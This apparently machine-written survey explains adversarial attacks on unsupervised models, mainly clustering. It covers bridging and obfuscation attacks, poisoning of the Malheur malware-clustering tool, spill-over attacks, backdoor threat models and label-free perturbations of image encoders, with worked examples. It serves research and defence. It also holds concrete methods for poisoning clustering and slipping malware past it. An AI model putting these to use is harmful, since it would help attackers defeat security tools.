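# Adversarial attacks on unsupervised models: clustering, autoencoders, GANs, diffusion models and transformers

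## What counts as an attack when there are no labels

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a manipulation of its inputs or training data meant to produce an output that the model's owner does not want. Most research on such attacks concerns supervised classifiers, which learn from examples marked with the correct answer (the label) and then assign labels to new examples. An attacker who targets a classifier wants it to assign a wrong label. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines unsupervised learning as training models on unlabelled data. Such models return groupings, reconstructions, new images or vectors, and there are no correct labels to check these against. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, found much less work on attacks against unsupervised models than on attacks against classifiers, though research on image encoders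 has since narrowed the gap.

### The models and what they return

Clustering groups data points by some similarity criterion. In *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, Biggio, Pillai and colleagues (2013) write it as a function f that takes a whole dataset D and returns a clustering C = f(D). The result may be a strict partition, a table of membership probabilities or a tree of nested groups.

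An autoencoder consists of an encoder network, which compresses an input into a short vector called the latent code, and a decoder network, which reconstructs the input from that code. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder returns a probability distribution over codes, and the decoder can also generate new data from codes sampled afresh.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, sets two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into samples, usually images, while the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Users keep the generator, which returns new samples. (The "adversarial" in the name refers to this contest and has nothing to do with an attacker.)

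A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to real images during training. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps until an image remains. Many diffusion models also take a text prompt that steers the result.

The transformer is an architecture that can be trained in several ways. It splits an input into pieces, such as fragments of words or patches of an image, and uses a mechanism called attention to determine how much each piece affects the processing of the others. Depending on its training, a transformer returns probabilities for the next piece of text, or an embedding, which is a vector that represents the input and lies close to the vectors of similar inputs.

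Contrastive learning is a training method that pulls together the embeddings of matching pairs, such as two altered copies of one photograph, and usually pushes those of other pairs apart. The trained encoder returns an embedding for each input, and other people then use these embeddings to build classifiers, search engines or identity checks.

CLIP and language models are unsupervised only in a loose sense. CLIP, an image-text model from OpenAI that appears throughout the attack literature, learns contrastively from images and their captions, many of which people wrote. A language model learns by predicting text, so its training targets come from the text itself. Both are usually grouped with clustering and autoencoders because nobody sorted their training examples into classes. However, an attacker who can write the caption of a training image controls something close to a label.

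### What replaces the label

Against a classifier f, the attacker looks for a small change δ to an input x that makes the loss on the correct label y as large as possible:

maximise loss(f(x + δ), y), with δ inside a fixed limit.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this expression at the centre of both attack and defence. Without y it is undefined. The attacker needs some other reference output, and the model itself can supply one, because f(x), its output on the unaltered input, is always available to anyone who can run it. An untargeted attack then becomes

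maximise distance(f(x + δ), f(x)),

and a targeted attack, which aims at a chosen output t, becomes

minimise distance(f(x + δ), t).

The distance depends on what the model returns. For example, it can be the pixel differences between reconstructions or the angle between two embeddings. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026), t is the embedding of another image the attacker picked.

The substitution was first used to make classifiers more stable. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) trained them on images of which only some had labels, and for the rest it used the model's own current prediction as a "virtual" label. The same substitution is now routine in attack research. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) and *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), which both propose defences for CLIP, each include a category of "label-free attacks" that push an image's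 embedding away from its clean embedding. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes an attacker who would want this because she knows the image encoder but not what its users have built on it, and so has no task labels to target.

An attacker loses very little by working without labels when the task is classification, but can lose more on other tasks. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) compared attacks with and without labels on vision transformers that classify photographs. On one model, a standard attack using the true labels succeeded on 99.9% of images, and an attack using only the clean embedding succeeded on 97.9% under the same perturbation limit. The gap was wider when the task was to estimate depth from a photograph. The embedding attack raised one model's error from 0.46 to 1.07,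 while an attack built for the depth task raised it to 2.74. A large shift in the embedding evidently damages most downstream tasks, but a different shift may damage a given task more.

An attack on a model trained without class labels may still need labels. In *Beyond Decision Boundaries*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked systems that decide whether two pen marks or signatures come from the same hand. Their method pushes matching pairs apart and pulls non-matching pairs together, so training it requires a match or non-match label for every pair. It cut one system's accuracy from 95.4% to 38.6%. Because that system was so accurate before the attack, its own decisions on unaltered pairs would probably have worked in place of the labels.

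Clustering looks like a harder case. *Strong Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Unsupervised Machine Learning Models* (2019) argues that targeted attacks carry over poorly to clustering because it has no true labels or cost function to guide them. The point about labels seems too strong, since Biggio and colleagues had already let the attacker specify the clustering she wants and measure how far the actual result lies from it. The lack of a cost function is a real difficulty, because many clustering algorithms offer no gradient to follow towards that goal.

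### The limit and the search

Without a limit on δ, the problem is trivial because the attacker could replace the whole input. The two most common limits are on the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single input value, and the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, an L-infinity limit of 8/255 lets each of the 150,528 values change by about 0.03. Changing them all by that much gives an L2 norm of about 12.2. An attacker with only that L2 limit could instead change about 148 values all the way from 0 to 1. Zhao and colleagues apply both limits, to rule out conspicuous specks as well as a large total change.

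Either norm is only a rough measure of whether a person would notice the change. Mądry and colleagues leave better measures of visual similarity to later work. For malware, the constraint is instead that the altered program must still run.

Attackers usually search within the limit by following the gradient, which shows whether to increase or decrease each input value slightly to raise the distance. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of the full permitted size. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and projects the result back inside the limit after each one, which for an L-infinity limit means clipping the change to each input value.

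A toy encoder turns two pixel values into a code of two numbers, f(x₁, x₂) = (2x₁ − x₂, x₁ + 3x₂). The input (0.50, 0.20) has the clean code (0.80, 1.10). The attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.03 and uses a step size of 0.02. At δ = (0, 0) the distance to the clean code is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient of the squared distance is also zero and gives no direction for the first step. The attacker therefore starts from a small random change, such as δ = (0.02, −0.01). This moves the code to (0.85, 1.09), a distance of 0.051 from the clean code, where the gradient of the squared distance is (0.18, −0.16). PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so it raises the first pixel by 0.02 and lowers the second by 0.02, which gives δ = (0.04, −0.03). The first entry exceeds the limit, so PGD clips it to 0.03. The perturbed input (0.53, 0.17) has the code (0.89, 1.04), which is 0.108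 from the clean code, about twice the distance before the step.

More steps don't help here, because they push δ into the same corner. Yet δ = (0.03, 0.03) would have given a distance of 0.124. PGD finds a local maximum, and which one depends on where it starts. Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters in practice by restarting the search from 100,000 random points for each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers, so the starting point hardly mattered for their classifiers. However, they measured a classifier's loss, and the result may not hold for distances between embeddings.

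*Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (2024) gives realistic settings for a typical attack on image encoders. The attack starts by adding random noise to the image, then takes 20 steps of size 2/255 under an L-infinity limit of 8/255.

### Poisoning, backdoors and who controls the training

Perturbation attacks of this sort don't change the model. A poisoning attack adds or alters data that a model learns from or a clustering algorithm groups, and the poisoning rate is the share of the data that the attacker added or altered. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a small pattern in an image, a word in a prompt or a special input value. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and test data, since someone has to plant the trigger and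 later present it. If the trigger is an everyday word, an unsuspecting user could present it.

NIST distinguishes attackers who control the training data from those who control the model or its source code, and either kind can plant a backdoor. In a data-only attack, the attacker can change only the training data, for example by uploading images to the web that someone later collects. In a training-control attack, she trains or retrains the model herself and passes it on, perhaps through a model-sharing site. This lets her write the backdoor directly into the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. A success rate from the second setting is therefore little evidence of what an outsider with a few poisoned files could do.

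Researchers who study classifiers also distinguish poisoners who can falsify labels from "clean-label" poisoners, who cannot. This distinction does not apply to models trained without labels, except where captions take the place of labels.

### The attacker's goal, knowledge and capability

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Biggio and colleagues had to change several parts of this scheme to adapt it from classifiers to clustering.

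Biggio and colleagues describe the attacker's goal along two axes. The first is whether the attack affects the grouping of particular samples (targeted) or may affect any of them (indiscriminate). (Rios Insua and colleagues instead call an attack targeted if it is aimed at a few defenders, and work on perturbations uses the word for attacks aimed at a chosen output.) The second is the kind of harm. Against a spam filter, an integrity violation means slipping a malicious message past it. Clustering has no malicious class, so Biggio and colleagues redefine the term as moving specific samples into a different group while disturbing the rest as little as possible. An availability violation worsens the whole clustering as much as possible. Privacy attacks aim to extract information about the training data, the users or the model.

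One scheme divides an attacker's knowledge into four parts: the data, the features computed from each sample, the algorithm, and its parameters, including how it was initialised. An attacker who has all four has perfect knowledge. One who lacks the data may still gather a similar set from the same source. For neural networks, an attack is commonly called white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the model's parameters, and black-box if she has access only to its inputs and outputs. A black-box attacker often develops her attack on a surrogate model that she trains or obtains, and relies on transfer, which means that an attack made for one model also works against a different one.

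Rios Insua and colleagues object that attackers almost never have white-box knowledge in practice, except perhaps insiders. NIST defends the assumption as a way to test against the worst case. The objection is now much weaker for image encoders, because anyone can download CLIP's weights. The online attack by Zhao and colleagues is black-box, as they say, but they trained the network that produces its perturbations with white-box access to the system under attack.

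Clustering differs most from classification in the attacker's capability. A classifier learns first and then labels new inputs, so an attacker can interfere at either stage. Ordinary clustering has no separate test phase. Its result, f(D), is computed from the whole dataset at once, so any manipulated point is part of the data that determines the result. Adding a point a leads to a new run, f(D ∪ {a}), which may regroup points that the attacker never touched. Biggio and colleagues therefore limit how many points the attacker may add and, where the samples must keep working as malware or spam, how far she may alter each one. Their example is malware that security firms collect on honeypots, which are machines left open on purpose. An attacker can send a few samples there without access to the rest of the collection. Clustering does have a test phase when a trained network assigns new images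 to clusters.

### How researchers score an attack

Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures the agreement between two groupings of the same points, from 0 for none to 1 for complete agreement. It is the information that one grouping gives about the other, divided by a normalising term, commonly the average of their entropies. The entropy of a grouping is the uncertainty about which group a random point belongs to. Renaming the groups does not change NMI. If four points form two pairs and an attack moves one point across, the new groups have three points and one. The old and new groupings share 0.31 bits of information and their average entropy is 0.91 bits, so NMI falls from 1 to 0.34. The drop is this large because there are only four points.

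For generated images the usual score is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. Researchers pass real and generated images through Inception, an image classifier, and record its internal features. They then compare the means and covariances of the two sets as if both followed normal distributions:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

Here μ is a mean, Σ is a covariance matrix and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better. Backdoor studies mostly use FID to measure clean performance, which is how well the attacked model still works on ordinary inputs. FID describes a whole collection of images, so a generator with an excellent FID may still return the attacker's picture whenever the trigger appears.

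Researchers answer that second question with the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. The aim varies from study to study and even within one, so two rates of 90% may measure entirely different things. Silva and colleagues count a wrong class as a success in classification, but in caption search they count an image as a success if no correct caption appears in the first one, five or ten results. For a backdoor, success usually means that the trigger produced the planted output.

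Researchers also often score these attacks with labels that were not used to train the model. In one test, Silva and colleagues perturbed 1,000 ImageNet photographs using only CLIP's image embeddings, then asked CLIP to choose among class names. Its accuracy, measured against ImageNet's human labels, fell to 0.1%. NMI scores for clustering usually depend on such labels too. Labels make it easier to compare different attacks, but they miss some of the damage. An embedding may move a long way without changing the predicted class, and the attack then counts as a failure even if an image search would now return different pictures. An input that the model already got wrong may count as a success, unless the researchers also report performance on unperturbed inputs. Biggio and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing the clustering before and after the attack without labels, though the distance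 between two clusterings does not show whether the original one was any good.

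## Single-linkage, Ward and k-means clustering: added and altered data points

Single-linkage clustering starts with every data point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The distance between two clusters is the distance between their closest members. The merges form a tree, and the user gets a grouping by picking a cutoff distance and undoing every merge made at a greater distance. In 2013 Biggio and colleagues chose this algorithm as their test case because security researchers often used it, for example to sort malware into families.

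Single-linkage clustering merges two clusters as soon as one member of each lies within the cutoff distance of each other, however far apart their other members are. An attacker can exploit this by placing a new point in the gap between two clusters to join them. This attack is called bridging, and Biggio and colleagues credit the idea to work by Dutrisac and Skillicorn.

### The distance between two clusterings

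To measure the damage, Biggio and colleagues write a clustering as a table Y with a row for each point and a column for each cluster. An entry is 1 if the point belongs to the cluster and 0 otherwise. The product YYᵀ then has a 1 wherever two points share a cluster. If Y is the clustering before the attack and Y' the one after it, the distance between them is

d(Y, Y') = ‖YYᵀ − Y'Y'ᵀ‖,

where the Frobenius norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For strict groupings, this is the square root of the number of ordered pairs of points that share a cluster in one clustering but not in the other. Renaming the clusters doesn't change it.

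In the poisoning attack, the attacker may add up to m points anywhere within the range of the data to make d as large as possible. Only the original points count towards d, so the clusters that the added points land in do not directly increase it.

With a cutoff of 1.6, single-linkage splits the points 0, 1, 4 and 5 into {0, 1} and {4, 5}, because the gap between 1 and 4 is 3. If the attacker adds a point at 2.5, it lies 1.5 from both 1 and 4, so all five points merge into one cluster. Four pairs of original points that were in different clusters are now in the same one. Each pair counts twice, so d = √8, or about 2.83. But a defender who lowers the cutoff to 1.2 gets {0, 1}, {2.5} and {4, 5}, which is the original grouping with the added point in its own cluster.

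The attacker does better with two points, at 2 and 3. All neighbouring points are now 1 apart, so any cutoff of 1 or more merges everything and any smaller cutoff separates everything. Merging again gives a distance of √8. Separating breaks up two pairs and gives a distance of √4 = 2, which is the smallest the defender can achieve.

Biggio and colleagues let the defender pick the best cutoff in this sense after every added point. No real defender could do that, since it requires knowing the clean clustering. They made the assumption so that the measured damage would be the least that a given set of attack points can cause. The assumption also affects the form the damage takes. In the example, the defender prefers splitting the clusters to letting them merge, and the same happened in the experiments.

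### Choosing the bridges

Single-linkage clustering has no gradient for an attacker to use, and testing every possible position would mean rerunning the clustering an enormous number of times. Biggio and colleagues therefore tested only the midpoints of the links that the current cutoff removes from the tree, which are natural places for a bridge. If the cutoff leaves k clusters, there are k − 1 such midpoints. The attacker adds a point at the best midpoint, updates the clustering and repeats.

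They tried three ways to pick the best candidate. "Bridge (Best)" reruns the clustering with each candidate in turn and keeps the one that raises d most. "Bridge (Hard)" avoids these reruns by assuming that every candidate would merge its two neighbours. "Bridge (Soft)" replaces the ones and zeros in Y' with estimated probabilities of membership, based on how close each point lies to the members of each cluster. This makes it more likely to start on a wide gap between two large clusters, which may take several points to close.

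The malware test used 475 samples described by six features of their web traffic, such as the number of requests and the average length of the addresses. The clean data formed about nine clusters. The attacker added up to 25 points, a poisoning rate of 5%, and the most effective attacks left 20 to 25 clusters. Bridge (Soft) split each original cluster into 2.8 pieces on average, against 2.4 for Bridge (Hard) and 1.5 for Bridge (Best). Bridge (Best) takes the most computation, so it is a little surprising that it was the weakest of the three, but it evaluates only one added point at a time and so misses gaps that take several points to close. Points placed at random had no effect because each became its own cluster.

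The attack had a larger effect on handwritten digits. Biggio and colleagues took 330 images each of 0, 1 and 6 from the MNIST collection, after discarding unusual examples so that each digit formed one clean cluster. Adding two images, or 0.2% of the data, raised the number of clusters to 100, the maximum the researchers allowed. With ten added images, each digit was split into about 34 clusters. These clusters hardly ever mixed different digits, so an analyst who looked at them could probably have merged them correctly by hand.

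The high number of dimensions probably explains why so few images had such a large effect. A bridge halves the gap between the closest 0 and 6, so keeping the two digits apart requires a cutoff below half the old gap. With 784 pixel values per image, even two images of the same digit are rarely that close. A cutoff low enough to break the bridge therefore also splits images of the same digit into separate clusters. High dimension did protect against random points, as Biggio and colleagues note, because a random image is far from all the others.

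### Hiding samples in an existing cluster

Biggio and colleagues call their other attack obfuscation. The attacker has some samples, such as malware she wants to pass off as another family, and may move each by at most a distance d_max. She minimises the distance between the resulting clustering and a target in which the original points stay grouped as before and her samples sit in a cluster of her choice. To do this, she moves each sample in a straight line towards the nearest member of the chosen cluster until it arrives or has moved by d_max. This time the defender picks the cutoff that best preserves the grouping the unaltered samples would have had.

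In the test, an attacker tried to hide 100 images of the digit 3 among 330 images of 6, in a dataset that also contained 0s and 1s. The attack worked almost perfectly when d_max was between about 3 and 4. With pixel values from 0 to 1, that is as large a change as turning 9 to 16 pixels from black to white. The altered images still looked like 3s.

Raising d_max above 4 made the attack less effective, and some of the 3s separated from the 6s again. At the smaller limit, some of the altered 3s had bridged the gap between the 6s and the rest of the 3s. When they moved further towards the 6s, a gap reopened between them and the remaining 3s. Biggio and colleagues suggest that a smarter attacker could alter only a few samples to form bridges, but they did not test this.

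### Malware that must still run

In both attacks the attacker has perfect knowledge and changes feature values directly. A real attacker has to produce a working program with those values. *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (Biggio, Rieck and colleagues, 2014) stud了 this problem using Malheur, an open-source tool that groups malware by its behaviour. Malheur processes logs of what each program does in a sealed test environment. It turns each log into a vector of ones and zeros that records which actions occurred, then scales the vector to length 1.

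The attacker in this study could add actions to existing malware but not remove any, so that the program would still do its original job. An ordinary midpoint between two samples isn't possible, because a program can't perform half an action. To build a bridge, the attacker copies one of the two neighbouring samples and adds actions from the other until the copy is about equally far from both. For example, a program that performs only action A and one that performs only action B are 1.41 apart after scaling, and a program that performs both is 0.77 from each. The method can fail because the closest available program is sometimes further from the two neighbours than they are from each other.

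The researchers had 3,131 samples from the original Malheur project, collected up to 2009, and 657 more recent ones from five families. They used half of each dataset to set the cutoff and attacked the other half. On the older data, adding 2% of poisoned samples (around 30 programs) reduced the number of clusters from 40 to 5, and adding 5% left a single cluster. The number of clusters rose in the 2013 experiments but fell here because the cutoff was fixed in advance, so the defender could no longer lower it to break the bridges.

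One attack used the true malware families to choose the bridges that most reduced the agreement between clusters and families. It did about as well as the attacks that only maximised d, so having the labels helped the attacker little.

The attack was weaker on the recent malware, where it stalled before all the clusters had merged. Biggio and colleagues suspect that the attacker had fewer actions to add in this dataset. That explanation seems weak, since the recent data had 78 distinct actions and the older data had only 85. The damage was still large, with d reaching 250. They read this as 250 changed pairs of samples, but d is the square root of the number of changed ordered pairs, which counts each pair twice. A d of 250 therefore corresponds to 250²/2 = 31,250 changed pairs, or 58% of all the pairs among 329 samples.

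The study is more realistic than the 2013 experiments, but the attacker still knew all the data and the cutoff. The researchers also switched off a feature of Malheur that first summarises the data with a small set of representative samples. They say the attack would need substantial redesign to work with this feature on.

### Altering one point to move others

Adding bridges is an attack on one particular algorithm. In *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms*, Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra (2019) looked for an attack that doesn't require knowing which algorithm is in use. The attacker alters one existing point so that other, unaltered points, called "spill-over" samples, change cluster. One of their examples is a tool that groups Android apps to detect plagiarism. If the developer of one copied app could cause other copied apps to be misgrouped, users might lose confidence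 in the tool without knowing why it had got worse.

K-means shows how spill-over works. The algorithm looks for the division into a chosen number of clusters that minimises the total squared distance from each point to its cluster's mean. For the points 0, 1, 4, 7, 8 and 9, the best two clusters are {0, 1, 4} and {7, 8, 9}, with a total of 10.67. Their means are 1.67 and 8, so the boundary between them is at 4.83, and 4 falls in the left cluster.

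Now the attacker changes 9 to 5. Keeping the old groups would give a total of 13.33, but {0, 1} and {4, 5, 7, 8} give 10.5. The boundary between the new means, 0.5 and 6, is at 3.25, so the point 4 changes cluster although the attacker didn't alter it.

Most k-means software isn't guaranteed to find the best clustering. It starts from a guess, assigns each point to the nearest mean, recomputes the means and repeats until nothing changes. If it started from the old groups in this example, it would stop there, because 4 is still slightly closer to the old left-hand mean. So spill-over can depend on the starting guess as well as on the attack.

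The attack by Chhabra and colleagues takes two clusters and picks the sample in one that lies nearest to the centre of the other. It then uses a general-purpose optimiser to search for a change to this sample that maximises the same distance d that Biggio and colleagues used. The optimiser needs only the clustering that results from each trial change, so the attack is black-box. But the attacker must have the whole dataset and be able to get altered versions of it clustered repeatedly, which few people who send malware to a security firm could do.

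They also wanted the altered sample to escape an outlier check, so they limited the change to each feature using a measure of how central a point is among the values of the existing clusters. The limit was meant to keep the altered sample out of the most extreme 10% of the data.

Most of the tests used Ward clustering, which also builds a tree by merging clusters. At each step it makes the merge that least increases the total squared distance of points from their cluster means. On small images of the digits 1 and 4, altering one 4 moved 24 of the 181 samples in its cluster into the other cluster. With 8s and 9s, the attack moved 21 of 164. On MNIST images, it moved 11 of 192 samples for 1s and 4s but only 2 of 176 for 2s and 3s.

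The attack changed k-means clusters less. In measurements of wheat kernels, 2 of the 79 samples in one cluster moved to another, and in recordings of hand postures, 5 of 209 did. These counts include the altered sample, so one unaltered kernel and four unaltered postures switched clusters.

Chhabra and colleagues also prove a theorem about k-means, but it is weaker than their summary suggests. Suppose the attacker moves a point x out of a cluster with n₁ members and mean c₁, and places it on the mean of the other cluster. The first mean then shifts by (x − c₁)/(n₁ − 1), away from the point that left. Another point spills over only if it was already close enough to the boundary for this shift to change its cluster. The theorem shows that spill-over can happen, not that every dataset contains a point that allows it. The proof of a further theorem shows that spill-over can still happen, but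 not that it must, when the attacker knows only roughly how the defender measures distance.

### A genetic algorithm on the same tests

In *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering*, Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo (2020) replaced the optimiser with a genetic algorithm. It starts with one random set of changes. In each round it picks an earlier set, favouring those that did more damage, and mixes it with the most recent one. It then adds random noise to some entries and resets a few to zero. The attacker scores each new set by running the defender's clustering algorithm, keeps every set she has tried and uses the best.

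The score combines the new clustering's similarity to the original with a penalty equal to the number of changed values times the largest change. The attacker wants both to be low. To speed up the search, the algorithm allows only changes that push samples towards the mean of the target cluster.

Cinà and colleagues prove that their algorithm will almost surely reach the best possible attack if it runs forever. This is weak evidence about how well a run of 150 rounds will do, since any search that can eventually try every option has the same guarantee. They also make a more useful practical comparison by repeating the four Ward tests of Chhabra and colleagues, again altering only one sample, with the same limit on the change to each pixel and with half that limit.

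| Digits, altered digit first | Size of its cluster | Moved by Chhabra and colleagues | Moved by Cinà and colleagues, half the limit | Moved by Cinà and colleagues, same limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 and 2 | 176 | 2 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| MNIST, 4 and 1 | 192 | 11 | 9.1 | 12.0 |
| Small images, 9 and 8 | 164 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Small images, 4 and 1 | 181 | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The 3s and 2s were the only images on which the genetic algorithm clearly moved more samples than the earlier attack. There, under the full limit, it also changed only 30 pixels on average, compared with 413 for the earlier attack. On the MNIST 4s and 1s, its average of 12.0 samples varied too much between runs to count as an improvement on the earlier attack's 11. On the small images, both attacks moved the same number of samples, but the genetic algorithm generally changed fewer pixels.

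Cinà and colleagues also found that the earlier attack, by Chhabra and colleagues, had produced images with invalid pixel values. The attack limited how much each pixel could change but not its final value, so some pixels were brighter than the format allows. A simple range check would have caught these images, even though they had passed the much more elaborate outlier test. When Cinà and colleagues clipped the values back into range, the number of moved samples fell from 11 to 9 on the MNIST 4s and 1s and from 24 to 21 on the small 4s and 1s. It stayed at 21 on the small 9s and 8s. The attack therefore didn't depend on the invalid values, at least on these three tests.

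When the genetic algorithm attacked Ward clustering on the small images, it moved exactly 21 or 24 samples in every run, and removing the limit on the change did not raise the number. This may be because a whole branch of the tree changes cluster at once. The altered sample would slightly reduce the within-cluster variance added by a different merge, and every sample already in that branch would move with it.

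### Do averages protect against poisoning?

In their 2013 paper, Biggio and colleagues conjectured that algorithms based on averages, such as k-means, or on density estimates might resist poisoning better than single-linkage does, but would not necessarily resist obfuscation any better.

Adding points between two clusters can disrupt single-linkage without changing how k-means groups the original points. For example, both methods can split the points 0, 1, 4 and 5 into {0, 1} and {4, 5}. After points are added at 2 and 3, no single-linkage cutoff recovers these clusters. The best two k-means clusters become {0, 1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}, so the original points stay grouped as before, because a few points in the gap have little effect on the two means.

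But k-means has a weakness that single-linkage doesn't. If the attacker instead adds a single point at 10, the best two k-means clusters are {0, 1, 4, 5} and {10}, because isolating 10 reduces the total squared distance to the cluster centers more than separating the original groups does. Single-linkage with a cutoff of 1.6 would put the new point in its own cluster and keep the original groups separate. The 2013 attacks could not have done this, since they were limited to points within the range of the data. So the conjecture is plausible for bridges, but a defender who uses k-means needs to remove outliers first.

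The k-means experiments on real data are consistent with this, since altering one sample moved at most four others to a different cluster. The genetic algorithm did better than the original attack on one of the Ward tests, but on both k-means datasets it moved no more samples and its only advantage was that it needed smaller changes. The shift in a cluster's mean also shrinks as the cluster grows, so a single altered point should have less effect in a larger dataset.

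Ward clustering is a problem for the conjecture because it also uses means, yet altering one image moved up to 24 samples to other clusters. Averaging seems to help less when the algorithm makes a long series of merges and never revisits them, because a small change to a mean can alter an early merge and the later merges that depend on it.

The evidence on density-based methods is limited. Cinà and colleagues mention an attack by Crussell and Kegelmeyer (2015) that can merge arbitrary clusters found by DBSCAN, a popular algorithm that joins dense regions of points. This shows that DBSCAN is vulnerable, but not whether it is more or less vulnerable than single-linkage.

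An attacker who can alter many samples at once can damage all of these methods. Cinà and colleagues grouped 800 images of ankle boots and 800 of shirts from Fashion-MNIST and altered between 1% and 60% of the boots. Agreement with the original grouping fell steadily for k-means, Ward clustering and spectral clustering, which groups points using a graph of their similarities. K-means held up somewhat better than spectral clustering. The attack also worked when the attacker prepared it on a different sample from the same dataset, a more realistic assumption than full access to the data. At the upper end, however, the attacker could change most of the boot images almost completely, and no algorithm should be expected to recover the original groups after that.

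Obfuscation is less in doubt. *Strong Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Unsupervised Machine Learning Models* describes an attack that pushes images of one digit into another digit's cluster. The test used 100 altered images, 25 made against each of four algorithms, including k-means and Ward clustering. Every image also fooled the other three algorithms. However, the attack could add up to 40 to pixel values that only range from 0 to 16, so the changes were effectively unlimited. The paper presents the figure as a worst case.

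None of these experiments settles the conjecture. The single-linkage tests added points and measured damage to the whole clustering, while the later tests altered points and counted how many samples changed clusters. A fair test would run the same attack on both kinds of algorithm, with the same data and poisoning rate. The results suggest that k-means resists a small number of poisoned points within the range of the data better than single-linkage does, but that not every method that uses averages shares this advantage.

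### Convex clustering and a condition for stability

Convex clustering makes it possible to say in advance that some changes will have no effect. It gives each point xᵢ its own representative yᵢ and chooses the representatives to

minimise ½ Σ‖yᵢ − xᵢ‖² + γ Σ wᵢⱼ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖.

The first sum keeps each representative near its point, and the second pulls the representatives together. The weight wᵢⱼ sets how strongly representatives i and j attract each other, and γ sets the overall strength. Two points belong to the same cluster if their representatives coincide. The problem always has exactly one solution, so the result, unlike that of k-means, doesn't depend on a starting guess.

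*Bilevel Models for Adversarial Learning and A Case Study* (Zheng and Li, 2025) builds on an earlier theorem that gives a range of γ for which the method is certain to recover a given grouping. If the weights meet a further condition, the lower end of the range depends on the largest distance within a cluster and the upper end on the distances between cluster means. Anyone who knows how the data have changed can compute the new range. If it still contains γ, the clustering has not changed.

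For the points 0, 1, 4 and 5 with all weights equal to 1, the range runs from 0.5 up to but not including 1. Suppose the defender uses γ = 0.7. If the attacker moves the point at 1 to 1.3, the lower end rises to 0.65 and the grouping stays the same. If she moves it to 1.5, the lower end rises to 0.75 and the point splits from its neighbour at 0. In general, though, a γ outside the range only means that the guarantee no longer applies.

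Zheng and Li found experimentally that convex clustering withstood moderate changes to the data, and that the damage from larger changes rose in steps rather than smoothly. They also report that NMI did not work as a measure of damage for the attacker to maximise, but a measure based on the Rand index (the share of pairs of points on which two clusterings agree) did. Cinà and colleagues had found little difference between three measures, but these were the distance d and two chance-corrected scores, not plain NMI.

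The guarantee compares datasets of the same size, so it covers points that the attacker alters but not points that she adds. Added points can make convex clustering fail in the same way as single-linkage. With equal weights and γ = 0.7, adding one point at 2.5 pulls all five representatives to 2.5 and merges everything. A defender who lowers γ to 0.6 recovers the original groups. If the attacker adds points at 2 and 3 instead, no γ recovers them, because every point is separate below 0.5 and everything merges from 0.5 upwards. The distances from the original clustering are again 2 and √8. Weights that favour nearby pairs could change this result, but the uniqueness of the solution alone does not protect against a bridge.

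## Deep clustering: altered images and hidden triggers

K-means and Ward clustering work badly on raw photographs, because two pictures of the same dog can differ in nearly every pixel. Deep clustering uses a neural network to turn each image into an embedding and groups the embeddings instead. In *SPICE* (2021), a feature model produces the embedding and a second network, the clustering head, assigns the image to a cluster. The developers train the two networks separately, then together on pseudo-labels, which are the model's own more reliable cluster assignments treated as correct.

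After training, the developers freeze the network. It processes a new image x in one pass and outputs C(x), a list of probabilities, one for each cluster. The image joins the cluster with the highest probability. An attacker can therefore perturb an image at test time, as she could against a classifier. But the spill-over attacks on k-means and Ward clustering no longer work, because changing one image doesn't affect how the network assigns the others.

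### Pushing images out of their clusters

Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra (2022), in *On the Robustness of Deep Clustering Models*, attacked six deep clustering models, including SPICE. (Chhabra and Mohapatra had also worked on the 2019 spill-over attack.) If M is the list of probabilities for the clean image, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that will

maximise ‖M − C(x + δ)‖, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

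where both norms are L2. The model's clean output serves as the reference output, so the attacker needs no labels. She does assume that the clean assignment is usually right, since otherwise moving an image might correct a mistake.

Suppose that M = (0.90, 0.08, 0.02). The distance is largest, at 1.33, if the model assigns the altered image to the third cluster with certainty. Assigning it to the second with certainty gives 1.29. The objective therefore favours the least likely cluster, as Chhabra and colleagues say, but only slightly. With a limit on δ, the attacker will often do better with whichever cluster is easier to reach. For an uncertain image, the distance can grow even if the cluster doesn't change. If M = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), making the model certain of the first cluster gives a distance of 0.73.

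Chhabra and colleagues don't search for δ separately for each image. They train a generator network G that takes an image and returns a perturbation, together with a discriminator that tries to tell altered images from originals. Averaged over the images, the generator's training will

minimise L_GAN − a‖M − C(x + G(x))‖ + b · max(‖G(x)‖ − ε, 0).

The first term is low when the discriminator classifies altered images as originals, the second rewards a large change in the cluster probabilities, and the third penalises perturbations larger than ε. The weights a and b balance the three terms. Once trained, the generator produces a perturbation for any similar image in a single pass, without further access to the clustering model.

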